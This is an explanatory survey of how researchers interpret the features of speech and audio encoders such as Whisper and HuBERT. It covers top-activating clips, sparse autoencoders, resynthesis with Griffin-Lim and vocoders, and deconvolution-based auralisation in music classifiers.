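# Listening to the Features of Speech and Audio Encoders: Retrieved Clips, Resynthesis and Optimized Sounds

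## How speech encoders represent sound, and what it takes to hear a feature

A speech encoder is the part of an audio model that turns recorded sound into a sequence of vectors, each a list of several hundred numbers. The rest of the model uses these vectors to transcribe the speech, identify the speaker or generate new audio. Much of the research concerns three encoders. The Whisper encoder is part of a transcription system that OpenAI released in 2022. HuBERT and WavLM learn from raw audio without transcripts, by predicting stretches of sound hidden from them during training.

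Nobody assigned meanings to the numbers inside these models. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that should represent one property of the sound. It might track the consonant "m", a cough, the gap between two words, or nothing a person has a name for. Researchers can find out what a feature tracks in a text model by reading the passages where it is high, but with an audio model they have to listen. Sonification is any method that represents a feature by sound, and it requires getting audio out of systems that mostly produce none.

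### One second of speech in Whisper

Whisper works on audio at 16,000 samples per second. Before the audio reaches the neural network, a fixed procedure slides a 25-millisecond window along it in 10-millisecond steps, measures the energy at each frequency, pools the frequencies into 80 pitch bands and takes the logarithm. The result is a log-mel spectrogram, a picture of sound energy by time and pitch band, with 100 columns for each second of speech. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), who introduced Whisper in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, cut all audio into 30-second segments, so the full input is 3,000 columns wide. Shorter recordings get silence added at the end. Later versions of Whisper use 128 bands, according to *DiCoW* (2025), a paper that adapts Whisper to follow one speaker among several.

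Two small convolution layers come next. Each combines three neighbouring time steps, and the second advances two steps at a time, which halves the number of steps. This leaves Whisper with 1,500 frames for 30 seconds, or 50 for our one second. Each frame is a vector of 384 numbers in the smallest model, Whisper Tiny, and 1,280 in Whisper Large. The vectors then pass through the encoder's main layers, 4 in Tiny and 32 in Large, which keep the number of frames the same.

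HuBERT also produces one frame every 20 milliseconds, but it takes the waveform itself as input. A convolutional network shortens the waveform 320-fold, as *MSR-HuBERT* (2026) describes, and 320 samples last 20 milliseconds at 16,000 samples per second. WavLM's frames have the same length.

Dividing a frame's number by 50 therefore gives its time in the recording in seconds. Frame 150 is at 3.0 seconds, and frames 150 to 175 cover 3.0 to 3.5 seconds. Ellena Reid checked this on Whisper Tiny in the 2023 study *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*. In a recording that begins "hot ones", Reid replaced the encoder's final output for the first 50 frames with the output for silence, and those two words disappeared from the transcript. Doing the same to frames 150 to 175 removed "answer hot questions" from the middle of a sentence and left the rest of the transcript unchanged.

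Each frame reliably marks a 20-millisecond step in the recording, but its vector also reflects sound outside that step. Because of the convolutions, even the first vector for a frame draws on five spectrogram columns, about 65 milliseconds of sound. The main layers then mix information between frames through attention, which gives each frame a weighted blend of the others. When Reid restricted attention to the 75 nearest frames on either side (1.5 seconds each way), the transcript was still recognizable, though with errors. With 20 frames on either side, only "I'm joined today" was left. This is one recording and the smallest model, but it suggests that a frame in the deep layers depends on something like a second or two of context. At the end of a recording, frames in the added silence attend back to the last of the speech, so a high activation there need not mark any sound at that moment.

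### Units and directions

A unit is a single neuron, and its activation at a frame is one number. In an example from the course notes *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a unit receives the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, multiplies them by the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and adds the products to get 0.666. A function then sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the unit's activation is 0.666. The most obvious way to study a speech encoder, finding which sounds make each unit's activation large, works in some parts of the encoder but usually fails in others for geometric reasons.

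Each layer of Whisper's encoder has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which communicate through the residual stream, a running sum of vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each part reads from this sum by multiplying it by a matrix and writes back by adding the product of another matrix. If we rotate the whole stream, replacing each vector h with Rh, we can compensate by replacing every reading matrix W with WRᵀ and every writing matrix V with RV. Each part then receives WRᵀRh = Wh, as before, so the model behaves identically, but coordinate 17 of the stream now holds a mixture of what all the coordinates held. Since the architecture doesn't favour any particular arrangement, there is no reason to expect coordinate 17 to mean anything by itself.

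The feed-forward part is different because one of its steps treats each coordinate separately. It expands the stream to four times its width, 1,536 units in Whisper Tiny, and applies a function called GELU to each unit. GELU is a smooth version of the rule that sets negative numbers to zero. Applying the plain rule to the pair (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which the rule leaves unchanged. Rotating these units would therefore change the model, so training can favor lining properties up with individual units. Sadov starts with the feed-forward units for this reason in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, a 2024 study of Whisper. Many of these units do respond to recognizable phonemes, the consonants and vowels of speech.

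*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports an exception to the usual case above: individual stream coordinates in trained language models are somewhat special. The paper tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. Because this is a side effect of the training method, it doesn't guarantee that a coordinate stands for one kind of sound.

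Feed-forward units have a problem of their own: a unit can be polysemantic, responding to several distinct kinds of sound. One common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, holds that a layer represents more properties than it has dimensions and so has to spread them over overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions, and it can work on the residual stream as well as on units. If x is a layer's activation vector at one frame, the SAE computes

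f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

where E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that leaves most entries of f at zero. Training pushes x̂ towards x by reducing the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖². Written out, the second line says x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c, where d₁, d₂ and so on are the columns of D. Each column is a direction in the layer, and the matching entry of f says how strongly that direction is present at this frame. So an SAE feature, like a unit, yields 50 numbers per second of audio, and a researcher can line them up against the recording.

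Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained such networks on every encoder layer of Whisper Small and the base version of HuBERT, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and environmental sound. They chose a dictionary eight times as wide as the layer, which for Whisper Small means 6,144 features, with about 50 active at a time. When they retrained from different random starting values, over half of the features had a counterpart in the second dictionary that was active on much the same audio. The features are therefore fairly stable, but a sizeable share had no counterpart. Some features of a single SAE reflect its random start, so a researcher who sonifies one of them will hear partly the effects of the SAE's training and not only what the encoder represents.

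### The pattern that image research set

Given a unit or a direction, what input drives it hardest? Researchers on image networks took up this question first. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, considered searching a dataset for the images with the highest activation. They disliked having to decide how many images to keep and what those images had in common. Their alternative was to make the input. Write h(x) for the unit's activation on image x, and look for

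the x that maximizes h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

The constraint fixes the overall magnitude of the input. Without it, one could often raise the activation just by scaling up the pixel values, much as one could by turning up the volume of a sound.

They used activation maximization, which starts with random pixels and computes the gradient (how the activation would change with each pixel). They moved the image a step along the gradient, rescaled its pixel values to the average magnitude of the dataset's examples, and repeated until the activation stopped rising. On networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of photographs, they ran this from nine random starts per unit and mostly got the same pattern each time. According to Feucht and Bau's summary, early units in the digit networks responded to lines and curves in particular positions, and late units responded to whole digits.

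Chris Olah and colleagues applied the idea to GoogLeNet, a much larger network that classifies photographs, in *Feature Visualization* (2017). They argue for making inputs because real images mix up what causes an activation with what merely accompanies the cause. For example, Bykov, Deb and colleagues found in *DORA* (2022) that the photograph that most strongly activated an image classifier's "Siberian husky" output came from the class "dogsled", and that snowy backgrounds scored high too. But free optimization tends to produce noise that a person cannot interpret, so researchers add constraints to keep the picture natural. The strongest constraint is to optimize inside a generative model trained on real images. The pictures then look like photographs, but it becomes hard to tell whether a given detail came from the network under study or from the generative model.

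Work on sound has the same trade-off and some extra obstacles. The University of Maryland's *Sonification* (2021), a project page, attributes the poorer understanding of audio networks to their inputs not being visual. Yadav (2021), in *Interpreting Intermediate Feature Representations of Raw-Waveform Deep CNNs by Sonification*, complains that most work on networks that take raw audio still relied on visual inspection and signal analysis.

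### Getting back to sound

Optimizing the input of an image network produces a picture that we can view directly. Whisper takes a spectrogram as input, so an optimized input must be converted to audio before anyone can listen to it.

A short window of sound is a sum of waves at different frequencies. The full analysis, called the short-time Fourier transform, gives two things for each wave: its magnitude, and its phase, which is the point in its cycle where the wave stands. Magnitude and phase together are enough to rebuild the waveform. *Scalable Neural Vocoder from Range-Null Space Decomposition* (2026) writes the log-mel spectrogram as

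M = log(A|S|)

where S is the full transform. Taking |S| throws away the phase, and the matrix A then pools neighbouring frequencies into bands. In Whisper's case a window of 400 samples yields 201 frequencies, which A reduces to 80. The loss shows up in a simple count: one second of waveform is 16,000 numbers, one second of spectrogram is 8,000, and so many different waveforms share each spectrogram.

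The classic remedy is the Griffin-Lim algorithm, from 1984. Aalto University's *The Griffin-Lim algorithm*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that phase can't be recovered from one magnitude alone. But neighbouring windows overlap (Whisper's share 15 of their 25 milliseconds), so their phases must be consistent with each other. The algorithm starts with random phases and converts the result into a waveform. It then analyses that waveform, keeps the new phases, restores the original magnitudes, and repeats. Each round makes the windows more consistent. In the textbook's demonstration on speech, 32 rounds give good overall quality with distortion that is fairly easy to hear. *Phase reconstruction from amplitude spectrograms based on von-Mises-distribution deep neural network* (2018) describes extra reverberation and a smeared quality known as phasiness as typical artifacts.

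The problem is worse when the spectrogram never came from a recording. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois note that a spectrogram generated by a neural network may not match any waveform. *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms* (2018) adds that Griffin-Lim may never reach good quality on artificial spectrograms, however long it runs. If someone optimizes a Whisper spectrogram until a unit fires and then converts it to audio, the resulting sound only approximates that spectrogram, and the unit may not respond to it. A quick check is to run the sound back through Whisper and read the unit's activation.

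Neural vocoders replace the repeated guessing with a network that has learned, from many recordings, which waveform usually goes with which spectrogram. A standard one is *HiFi-GAN* (Kong, Kim and Bae, 2020). Listeners rated its speech close to human recordings of a single speaker, and it ran 167.9 times faster than real time on one graphics processor. Phase is still the main difficulty for current vocoders, according to *PhaseGAN* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *Back to Mel* (2026) says the network gets the missing phase from a learned speech prior.

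Training on speech makes a vocoder's output clearer but less trustworthy as evidence of what a feature represents. Griffin-Lim has no built-in model of speech, so if its echoing output includes a recognizable "sh", the "sh" was in the spectrogram. A vocoder trained on speech may turn a vague smudge in the spectrogram into a clean consonant. *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* (2019) used activation maximization on a classifier of spoken commands and made the results audible with the WaveNet vocoder, so its listeners were judging both networks together.

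HuBERT and WavLM take waveforms as input, so sounds optimized for them need no phase recovery. But neither they nor Whisper's encoder outputs audio, and Whisper's decoder outputs text. To hear what a middle layer contains, researchers have to train a separate network that maps activations to sound, and that network adds its own learned biases, as a vocoder does. Audio codecs already include a decoder, because they compress sound into frame vectors and then turn those vectors back into sound. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains an SAE on a codec frame by frame for this kind of use. However, Aparin and colleagues tried SAEs on the codec EnCodec and dropped it from their study because its activations were not sparse enough.

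Clips also take longer to review than images, because a reader can take in a page of forty small images at a glance but must hear forty clips one after another. A single 20-millisecond frame sounds like little more than a click, so the listener also needs some of the sound around it. Reid handled this by playing two-second clips with the volume raised around the frame where the feature peaked. At ten such clips per feature, listening once to all 6,144 features in one layer of the Whisper Small SAE would take 34 hours.

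Researchers can make a feature audible in five ways, which differ in how much of the sound comes from the tool. They can play the top-activating clips, the real recordings on which the feature reaches its highest values. They can filter a recording down to the part that the feature depends on. They can train a decoder that resynthesizes speech from all of a layer's activations. They can scale one feature up or down before such a decoder runs, and listen for what changes. Finally, they can apply Erhan's method to audio, optimizing a sound until the unit fires, without using a recording.

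## Recordings that activate a feature most

A researcher can play a feature's top-activating clips without a decoder or vocoder and listen for what they have in common. The clips are real recordings, so a listener can nearly always recognize what is in them. The hard part is deciding which of the many things in a clip the feature responds to.

### From a dataset to a name

To find out what one feed-forward unit in Whisper Tiny responds to, we can run a dataset through the encoder and store the unit's activation at every frame. In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, Reid used 10,000 two-second clips of 100 frames each, which gives a million activations per unit. Storing them for all 1,536 units in a layer takes about 6 gigabytes at four bytes per activation. We can then look up the activations of any unit in the layer. The files grow quickly with bigger models, so *FREUD*, a program for searching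 Whisper's activations that Sadov published under the name ksadov, can also recompute them during each search, which saves disk space but takes longer.

Next we sort the clips by their peak, the highest value the unit reaches in each, and keep the top ten or so. Then we cut a window of sound around the peak frame. People speak roughly a dozen phonemes a second, so a two-second window can hold more than twenty, and a listener wouldn't know which one to attend to. Raising the volume around the peak, as Reid did, solves this. If the loud part is an "m" in nine clips out of ten, we name the unit "m".

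Browsing units at random is slow, so the notes to *FREUD* recommend starting from a sound instead. Sadov uploads a short recording, sees which features it activates most, and checks whether the top clips for those features contain the same sound.

Sorting by peak is not the only option. Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, studied a language model that takes audio as input, and they argue that a brief burst of activation is a poor guide to what a feature means. They score each clip by

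r = μ · c

where μ is the feature's mean activation over the clip and c is its coverage, the share of frames on which it is above zero. Take two clips of 100 frames. In one, the feature reaches 10 for four frames and is zero elsewhere, so μ = 0.4, c = 0.04 and r = 0.016. In the other it stays at 0.5 for 60 frames, so μ = 0.3, c = 0.6 and r = 0.18. Sorting by peak puts the short burst first, while sorting by r puts the long, weak response first.

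They then used captioning software to name features from the chosen clips and compared the names with human labels on a set of everyday sounds. They scored the match with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of names that were right with the share of labels the names covered. Choosing clips by mean activation alone gave 0.42, by coverage alone 0.45, and by the product of the two 0.60. The comparison did not include sorting by peak activation. An "m" lasts only a few frames, so for consonants the product would give low ranks to the clips we want. It probably suits longer sounds such as rain or laughter better.

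### Window, context and dataset

The length of the window limits what a listener can notice. A quarter of a second is enough to hear a consonant, but it is too short to reveal a feature that tracks a sentence's rising tone. Longer clips are more likely to share other properties by chance. Most studies use windows of half a second to two seconds.

Raising the volume at the peak assumes that the feature responds to the sound at that frame, which may not be true because attention lets each frame draw on others. Each layer of Whisper Tiny has six attention heads, which run in parallel and each compute their own blend of frames. In the comments on the forum version of *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, Reid explained that about four of the six work almost normally when restricted to the nearest 10 frames, a fifth of a second each way. The remaining one or two draw on frames much further away.

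Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, measured how much a frame's activations reflect the neighbouring speech. They used the large versions of HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, a similar encoder. "B" differs from "d" roughly as "p" differs from "t", so if a layer represents such differences as directions, the activations for "b" minus those for "d" plus those for "t" should land near those for "p". They took only the middle frame of each speech sound, and this arithmetic worked well. It also worked, less often, when they sorted the same frames by the sound before or the sound after. It barely worked when they sorted them by a sound two positions away.

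The directions for the previous, current and next sound were also close to perpendicular. A layer can therefore have one direction for "this sound is nasal" and a separate one for "the last sound was nasal". A feature along the second direction would peak on the "e" of "net" and the "a" of "man". Someone who turned up the volume at those peaks would hear assorted vowels and might well miss the pattern, because the nasal sound came a tenth of a second earlier. This evidence comes from HuBERT and related models, and Whisper may differ.

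The dataset matters most, since a search can only return what is in it. *FREUD* searches LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, so a unit that responds to barking dogs will get a name based on whichever spoken sound is closest to a bark. Having too few examples of a sound causes a similar problem. ESC-50, a popular collection of everyday sounds, has 2,000 clips in 50 equal classes, so only 40 are coughs. If a researcher plays the top 100 clips for a perfect cough detector, at least 60 will be other sounds.

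The choice of dataset can change the name a listener gives a unit. Reid labels unit 38 of Whisper Tiny's third layer "microphone turning on". Sadov's notes to *FREUD*, based on audiobooks, suggest with a question mark that the same unit responds at the start of an exclamation. Both descriptions fit a sound that starts suddenly after quiet, and a listener might choose either, depending on whether the dataset has more clicking microphones or more exclamations.

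### Words and phonemes in Jasper

The University of Maryland researchers behind the 2021 sonification project page mentioned earlier applied the procedure to a whole speech recognizer, Jasper, which uses convolutions and no attention. Its encoder has 10 blocks of five layers, followed by a single layer that outputs probabilities for each letter at each frame. For every feature in every layer, the researchers found the 20 half-second segments with the highest activation. They put the segments online to play and counted the words and phonemes in them.

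A bar chart of the five most common words makes the clips quick to review. For one feature in a shallow layer, the common words seemed to share an "o" vowel, and the phoneme count tested that guess. But the counts are raw totals, so words such as "the" will tend to rank high for any feature because people say them often. Transcripts also leave out breath, pitch and background noise.

Most of the speakers in the recordings for the "o" feature were men, which the words alone did not show. The researchers called a feature gender-dominated if more than 90% of its segments came from one gender, which with 20 segments means at least 19. Many features in the shallow layers met this rule, and far fewer did in the deep ones. Chance is unlikely to explain this. Even if 70% of the dataset's speech came from men, a feature unrelated to gender would have at least 19 male segments less than 1% of the time.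 That calculation assumes independent segments, and several top segments may come from one speaker, so the true figure could be higher. The count also doesn't show which property of male voices activates the feature. The researchers suggest pitch, but men's and women's voices also differ in resonance.

A second ranking was meant to reduce the influence of individual voices. It averaged a feature's activation for each word or phoneme over all the speakers who said it, then listed the words or phonemes with the highest averages. A feature that responds to "o" and also to low voices will give 20 clips of men in the ordinary ranking, but the "o" stands out in the averaged one, because people with low voices say every vowel. The averaged ranking would be misleading for a feature that tracks only low pitch, because it would still produce a list of words, though the list would mean very little.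 Looking at both rankings guards against this.

Deeper layers responded to longer pieces of speech. The researchers measured a feature's complexity by the average number of phonemes in the words that activated it. This number rose with depth, as the activating words went from mostly short to mostly long. The bias towards common words can't have caused the trend, since common words are mostly short and the bias applies to every layer. Part of the trend follows from Jasper's design. Its convolutions combine only neighbouring frames, so an early layer covers too little time to respond to a long word as a whole. Whisper's attention can reach any frame from the first layer on, so it may not show the same progression.

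### Fifty units in Whisper Tiny

Reid tried to name the first 50 feed-forward units in the third of Whisper Tiny's four encoder layers. Forty got a name and ten got "N/A". Of the forty, 37 were named for speech sounds, two for noise and one for the microphone. Among the speech units, 28 had a single label, such as "m", "st" or "air", eight had several, such as "b/d" or "e/a", and one was just "vowels". Some sounds came up repeatedly, including "w", which was the label for three units.

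If these 50 are typical, somewhere between two thirds and nine tenths of the layer's units would get a name in the same way, which is a large share for units that nobody designed. But one person judged the clips by ear, and Reid gives no rule for how many clips had to agree before a unit got a name. A unit marked "N/A" may respond to several unrelated sounds, to a sound that English has no word for, or to something earlier or later than the amplified moment.

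Reid said on the forum that the first two layers had no "listenable" features and guessed that they respond to patterns of frequency. The fourth-layer examples Reid published include a unit for "said", one for "way" and "wait", and one for plain "f". This resembles the progression with depth in Jasper, but three selected units are weak evidence.

Reid also trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. The published examples for these features sound much like those for the units. One feature responds to "r", another to "p", another to the "l" in "lost", and another to "an", "in" and "on". Reid describes the features as highly interpretable but gives no count, so we can't tell whether a larger share of them could be named than the 40 in 50 for the units.

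In *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, Sadov repeated the search on audiobooks and found that the strongest activations matched Reid's table. This is useful because the recordings were different, but it is weaker than a blind test because Sadov had the table at hand and was checking for each sound it listed.

### Below the peak

The clips that activate a unit most show only its strongest responses. A unit might reach its ten highest values on "sh" and respond moderately to something else thousands of times. Dividing the range of activation into bands and listening to clips from each can reveal this. Reid did so with two units that had each seemed to respond to a single phoneme. Unit 1 responded to "sh", "ch" and "j" at different levels of activation, and unit 3 to "c" and "g". Reid concluded that units in audio models are polysemantic, as they are in image and text models.

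Sadov repeated the test on unit 1 and was less convinced. The sounds that came up ("sh", "tr", "s", "ch" and "dr") all somewhat resemble "j", so the unit could be a "j" detector whose activation reflects confidence, with similar sounds getting lower values. Neither reading is clearly wrong, because there is no standard for how different two sounds must be to count as distinct. "C" and "g" are about as close as two consonants get, since the tongue is in the same place for both and they differ mainly in whether the vocal cords vibrate. Finding both in one unit is therefore weak evidence of polysemanticity, while a unit that responded to "m" and to sirens would be strong evidence.

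Sadov also searched for the most negative activations of unit 0, the "m" unit. These clips also had an "m" at the marked moment, although a strongly negative value should mean that "m" is absent if the activation measures how much "m" is in the sound. The notes to *FREUD* report the same pattern for the first 50 units generally. In unit 1, strong positive activations often had a negative dip just before and just after, at values between −0.17 and −0.15. Sadov took this "bookending" as a sign that the units encode sounds in some nonlinear way.

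There is probably a duller explanation. Reid and Sadov both read the units after GELU, whose exact formula is

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An input of −3 gives −0.004, an input of −0.75 gives −0.17, and an input of 2 gives 1.95. The function never goes below −0.17. Now suppose that a unit's input is −3 in ordinary speech, climbs to 2 during an "m" and falls back. On the way up and on the way down it passes through −0.75, so the output dips to −0.17 on each side of the peak. These are Sadov's bookends, at the value he found. A search for the most negative activations will then return the edges of an "m", because those are the frames on which the input passes through −0.75. Reading the units before GELU would test this, since a truly negative response would then show up as a large negative number.

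### Larger models and other sounds

Sadov's autoencoders for larger versions of Whisper found features that were rare among the units of Whisper Tiny. In Whisper large-v3, one feature responds to "t" and "d", another to "s", and another to the whole word "you". Others respond to timing: noise at the beginning of a recording, silence before speech, or the start of speech after a silence. One is active in the gaps between words where a writer would put a comma, as is feed-forward unit 1110 in Whisper Tiny.

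Features that peak in pauses are hard to interpret by ear. Turning up the volume at the peak makes nothing audible, so the listener has to infer what the feature responds to from the words on either side. Even in Whisper Tiny, an autoencoder with only 200 features had one that was active at word boundaries, including those with no silence.

Sadov checked two feature names by changing each feature and reading the resulting transcript. Multiplying the comma feature by 100 filled the transcript of a test recording with commas. In Whisper Tiny, multiplying a "th" feature by −1 removed "th" from several places in the transcript of the same recording. The test used only one recording, but unlike the clips, it shows that the rest of the model uses these features as their names suggest.

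Whisper's encoder also represents sounds that don't belong in a transcript. Earlier research had found traces of background noise deep inside Whisper large-v1, so Sadov trained an autoencoder on activations from the middle of that model, using a large collection of sounds from online videos, and searched ESC-50 for the clips that activated each feature most. One feature responded to laughter and one to keyboard clacking. Several responded to mixtures: one to coughing, laughter and sneezing, another to sirens and the cries of animals and babies, and another to bells, buzzing and honking. The sounds in most of these mixtures are recognizably similar. A siren and a crying baby are both loud, high and drawn out, so the feature may track those qualities and not the source of the sound. The label "sirens, animal and infant cries" reflects ESC-50's categories as much as the feature.

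### Checking the names

Someone who listens to ten clips looking for a common sound will usually find one, so feature names need checking on other recordings. Aparin and colleagues did the most extensive work on this for speech encoders, with their autoencoders for Whisper Small and HuBERT.

They first matched features to phonemes. Software aligned 1,000 recordings of read speech with their transcripts, so that every frame had a known phoneme. They labeled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the frames on which the feature was active. They then tested the last layer of each encoder, counting a frame as correct if at least one active feature was labeled with that frame's phoneme. Accuracy was 0.92 for Whisper and 0.89 for HuBERT.

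These numbers are less impressive than they look, because about 50 features are active at once and English has only about 44 phonemes. Each frame gets many guesses and needs only one to be right, and active features with wrong labels don't lower the score. The score shows that phoneme features exist and together cover most English phonemes, but not that a typical feature is one of them. In another autoencoder trained on HuBERT, Parra (2025), in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, found that only a small subset of the features, those whose activation varied most, lined up consistently with phonetic events.

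In a stricter second check, Aparin and colleagues tested whether any single feature, with a suitable threshold, could separate clips with a given label from the rest. A feature passed if its F1 exceeded 0.5. The best feature for whispering, in the fourth layer of HuBERT, scored 0.6, which it would reach, for example, if 60% of the clips it flagged contained whispering and it flagged 60% of the whispered clips. Laughter, sighs and sneezes had reliable features in both encoders, but animal sounds and breathing did not. Even the successes are modest, and the scores are somewhat optimistic because the best of 6,144 features and many thresholds were chosen on the same clips.

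Software named the features that had no label to test. Frames on which a feature was above 0.1 were joined into two-second pieces, a captioning model described each piece, and GPT-4o mini summarized the captions. This method found features for ringing alarms, birds chirping and guitar playing that the dataset's labels had missed. It did badly on speech, describing a feature that responded to "ba" as "a man is speaking". The captioning model had learned mostly from music and sound effects, and joining the frames made its task harder, because pieces of one vowel from many voices, played in a row, resemble a crowd talking.

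Averaging one second of log-mel spectrogram around each strong activation worked better for features that respond to edges. If a feature marks the start of speech, the average is dark on the left and bright on the right. In the eleventh layer of HuBERT, one feature had this pattern and another, which marks the end of speech, had its mirror image. A listener might struggle to name either feature, since the sound at the peak differs from clip to clip.

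A feature correctly named "A" may be a good detector for that vowel while hundreds of other features also have information about it. Using recordings of people saying the letters of the alphabet, Aparin and colleagues removed features from HuBERT's last layer one at a time, starting with those that best distinguished "A" from the other vowels. A classifier stopped recognizing "A" only after they had removed about 1,150 features, 19% of the total, and it still recognized the other vowels until 27% were gone. Yet one or two of the best features were enough on their own to recognize a vowel. The number of removals needed depends on the classifier, and 160 to 400 were enough with the usual penalty on large weights.

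Some automatic methods use the lowest-ranked clips as well as the highest. To name units in models that classify everyday sounds, *AND* (Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) summarizes captions of the highest- and lowest-ranked clips, then deletes any point that appears in both. If every recording in the dataset is free of noise, for instance, "clear sound" describes both groups and doesn't help identify what the unit responds to. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly generates labels from one-second clips, using clips from unrelated features as a contrast. A human listener could easily make a similar comparison by playing ten random clips alongside the top ten.

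People find it hard to name what a feature's top clips have in common. When Wu and colleagues asked paid online workers to describe groups of clips, the answers were too poor to use, so they did the work themselves. They gave the best automatic summaries an average of 3.49 out of 5 for 120 units, with five clips each. Faisal and colleagues got higher ratings from expert listeners, 4.29 out of 5 for 50 autoencoder features against 2.13 for raw units. But they had first filtered for features whose top clips resembled each other, and the experts judged each name by those same clips. A high rating therefore shows that the name fits the clips that activate the feature most, but not that it predicts the feature's activation on new recordings. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) uses statistical tests to check the names of units on separate audio,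 and several units in its classifier pass.

### Sounds that occur together

Testing a unit's label on new recordings won't reveal a mistake if the new recordings have the same bias as the old ones. Suppose most train recordings are made outdoors and contain audible wind. A unit that responds to wind will have trains among its top clips, and it will also respond to new train recordings, so the test will appear to confirm the wrong label, "train".

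In *What Do Neurons Listen To*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) found signs of this in a general audio model trained without labels, with 12 layers of 3,072 units. Instead of looking only at the top clips, they computed the share of clips in each class on which each unit was active. They then used entropy to measure how evenly that activity was spread over the classes. A unit equally active on all 50 classes of ESC-50 would score ln 50, about 3.9, while one active only on coughs and dogs, equally often, would score ln 2, about 0.7. They counted units with low scores as specific to the classes on which those units were most active.

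When Kawamura and colleagues repeated this on a second dataset with similar classes, the "train" units overlapped more with the "wind" units of the other dataset than with its "train" units, and the "cough" units overlapped more with its "dog" units than with its "cough" units. They attributed the first result to wind in the background of train recordings and the second to a real similarity between some coughs and barks. The two cases would seem alike to a listener, because each gives a mixed set of clips. But in the first the unit responds to a sound that accompanies the train, while in the second it responds to something that a cough and a bark share.

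Many properties of speech tend to occur together. In English, "q" nearly always comes before a "w" sound, so a unit for "kw" and a unit for only the "k" sound of "q" could have almost identical top clips in a dataset of English speech. People also tend to raise their pitch when they speak loudly. The Jasper feature for "o" in male voices could be a feature for low resonance, which "o" also produces. A bigger dataset is more likely to contain exceptions, such as a quiet voice with a high pitch, but they appear among the top clips only if they activate the feature about as strongly as the ordinary pairs do.

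A clip alone doesn't show which of its properties is responsible for the activation. Raising the volume at the activation peak marks when it occurs, but a listener still hears a vowel, a voice, a room and a microphone at that moment. To find out which of them activates the feature, someone has to change the recording and run it through the encoder again. For example, they could filter the wind out of the train clip. If the activation stays high, the sound of the train was enough to produce it.

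## Recordings filtered down to the part a feature uses

A program can work out which parts of a recording's spectrogram a network's activations depend on most, turn down the rest and play the result. Nobody has to guess which sound matters beforehand, as they would to filter the wind out of a train recording. Researchers first did this with music.

### From a feature map back to music

Choi, Fazekas and colleagues (2015), in *Auralisation of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a convolutional network to classify songs as ballad, dance or hip-hop, using ten four-second clips from each of 8,000 songs on a Korean streaming service. The network reached 75% accuracy. It has five convolutional layers with 64 features each, and every feature produces a feature map, a grid of activations over time and frequency. They call turning one of these maps into sound auralisation. Choi, Fazekas and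 Sandler (2016) give the code for auralisation in *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Music Classification*.

The program computes the clip's short-time Fourier transform, sets the phases aside and passes the magnitudes through the network. Each layer slides 3×3 filters over its input and sets negative results to zero. It then shrinks the map by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block. If a block holds 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, only the 0.9 goes on to the next layer, and the program records its position in the block.

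Next the program keeps the map for one feature, sets the layer's other 63 maps to zero and works back towards the input. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed this method, called deconvolution, for image networks. To undo the pooling, the program puts the 0.9 back in its original corner and fills the other three cells with zeros. To undo a filter, it replaces each value with a copy of the filter's pattern, scaled by that value, and adds the copies where they overlap. The result is a grid the size of the original spectrogram. The program attaches the phases it had set aside and applies an inverse Fourier transform to produce a waveform.

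Choi and colleagues listened to the results for a Bach piano piece, two pop songs and a track by Eminem. In the first layer, where a feature covers about a tenth of a second, they mostly heard onsets, the moments when notes or drum hits begin. In the second layer, one feature was a stricter onset detector, another kept bass notes, and a third kept short fragments of melody. In the third layer, one feature isolated the kick drum with very good sound quality, and another responded to the start of sung and piano notes but hardly to cymbals and snares.

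Features were harder to name in the fourth layer, where each covers 0.6 seconds. In the fifth, where each covers 1.1 seconds and a band 1,270 Hz wide, the researchers called most of their examples "textures". One of these features responded almost only where strong percussion and harmony overlapped. Another was completely inactive on the Eminem track, the only hip-hop excerpt of the four. It may help to detect the genre, but one track isn't enough to establish that. The researchers chose and named the examples themselves, and they don't report how many of the 320 features they could name.

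There is also a reason to distrust the sounds from deeper layers. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that deconvolution through max-pooling largely gives back the input, whatever the network has learned. When many filters with random weights are applied to a small patch of the input, deconvolution returns values only to the positions that held the maximum in pooling. It therefore mostly brings back filters that responded positively to the patch, which are the ones that resemble it a little. Adding them up cancels their differences and keeps the resemblance, so the sum looks like the patch. Nie and colleagues also tried a trained image classifier on a photo of a tabby cat, and the deconvolved picture stayed almost the same whichever output they started from. Mahendran and Vedaldi, who also worked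 on image networks, had already argued that the heuristic steps in deconvolution make it hard to say exactly what its pictures mean.

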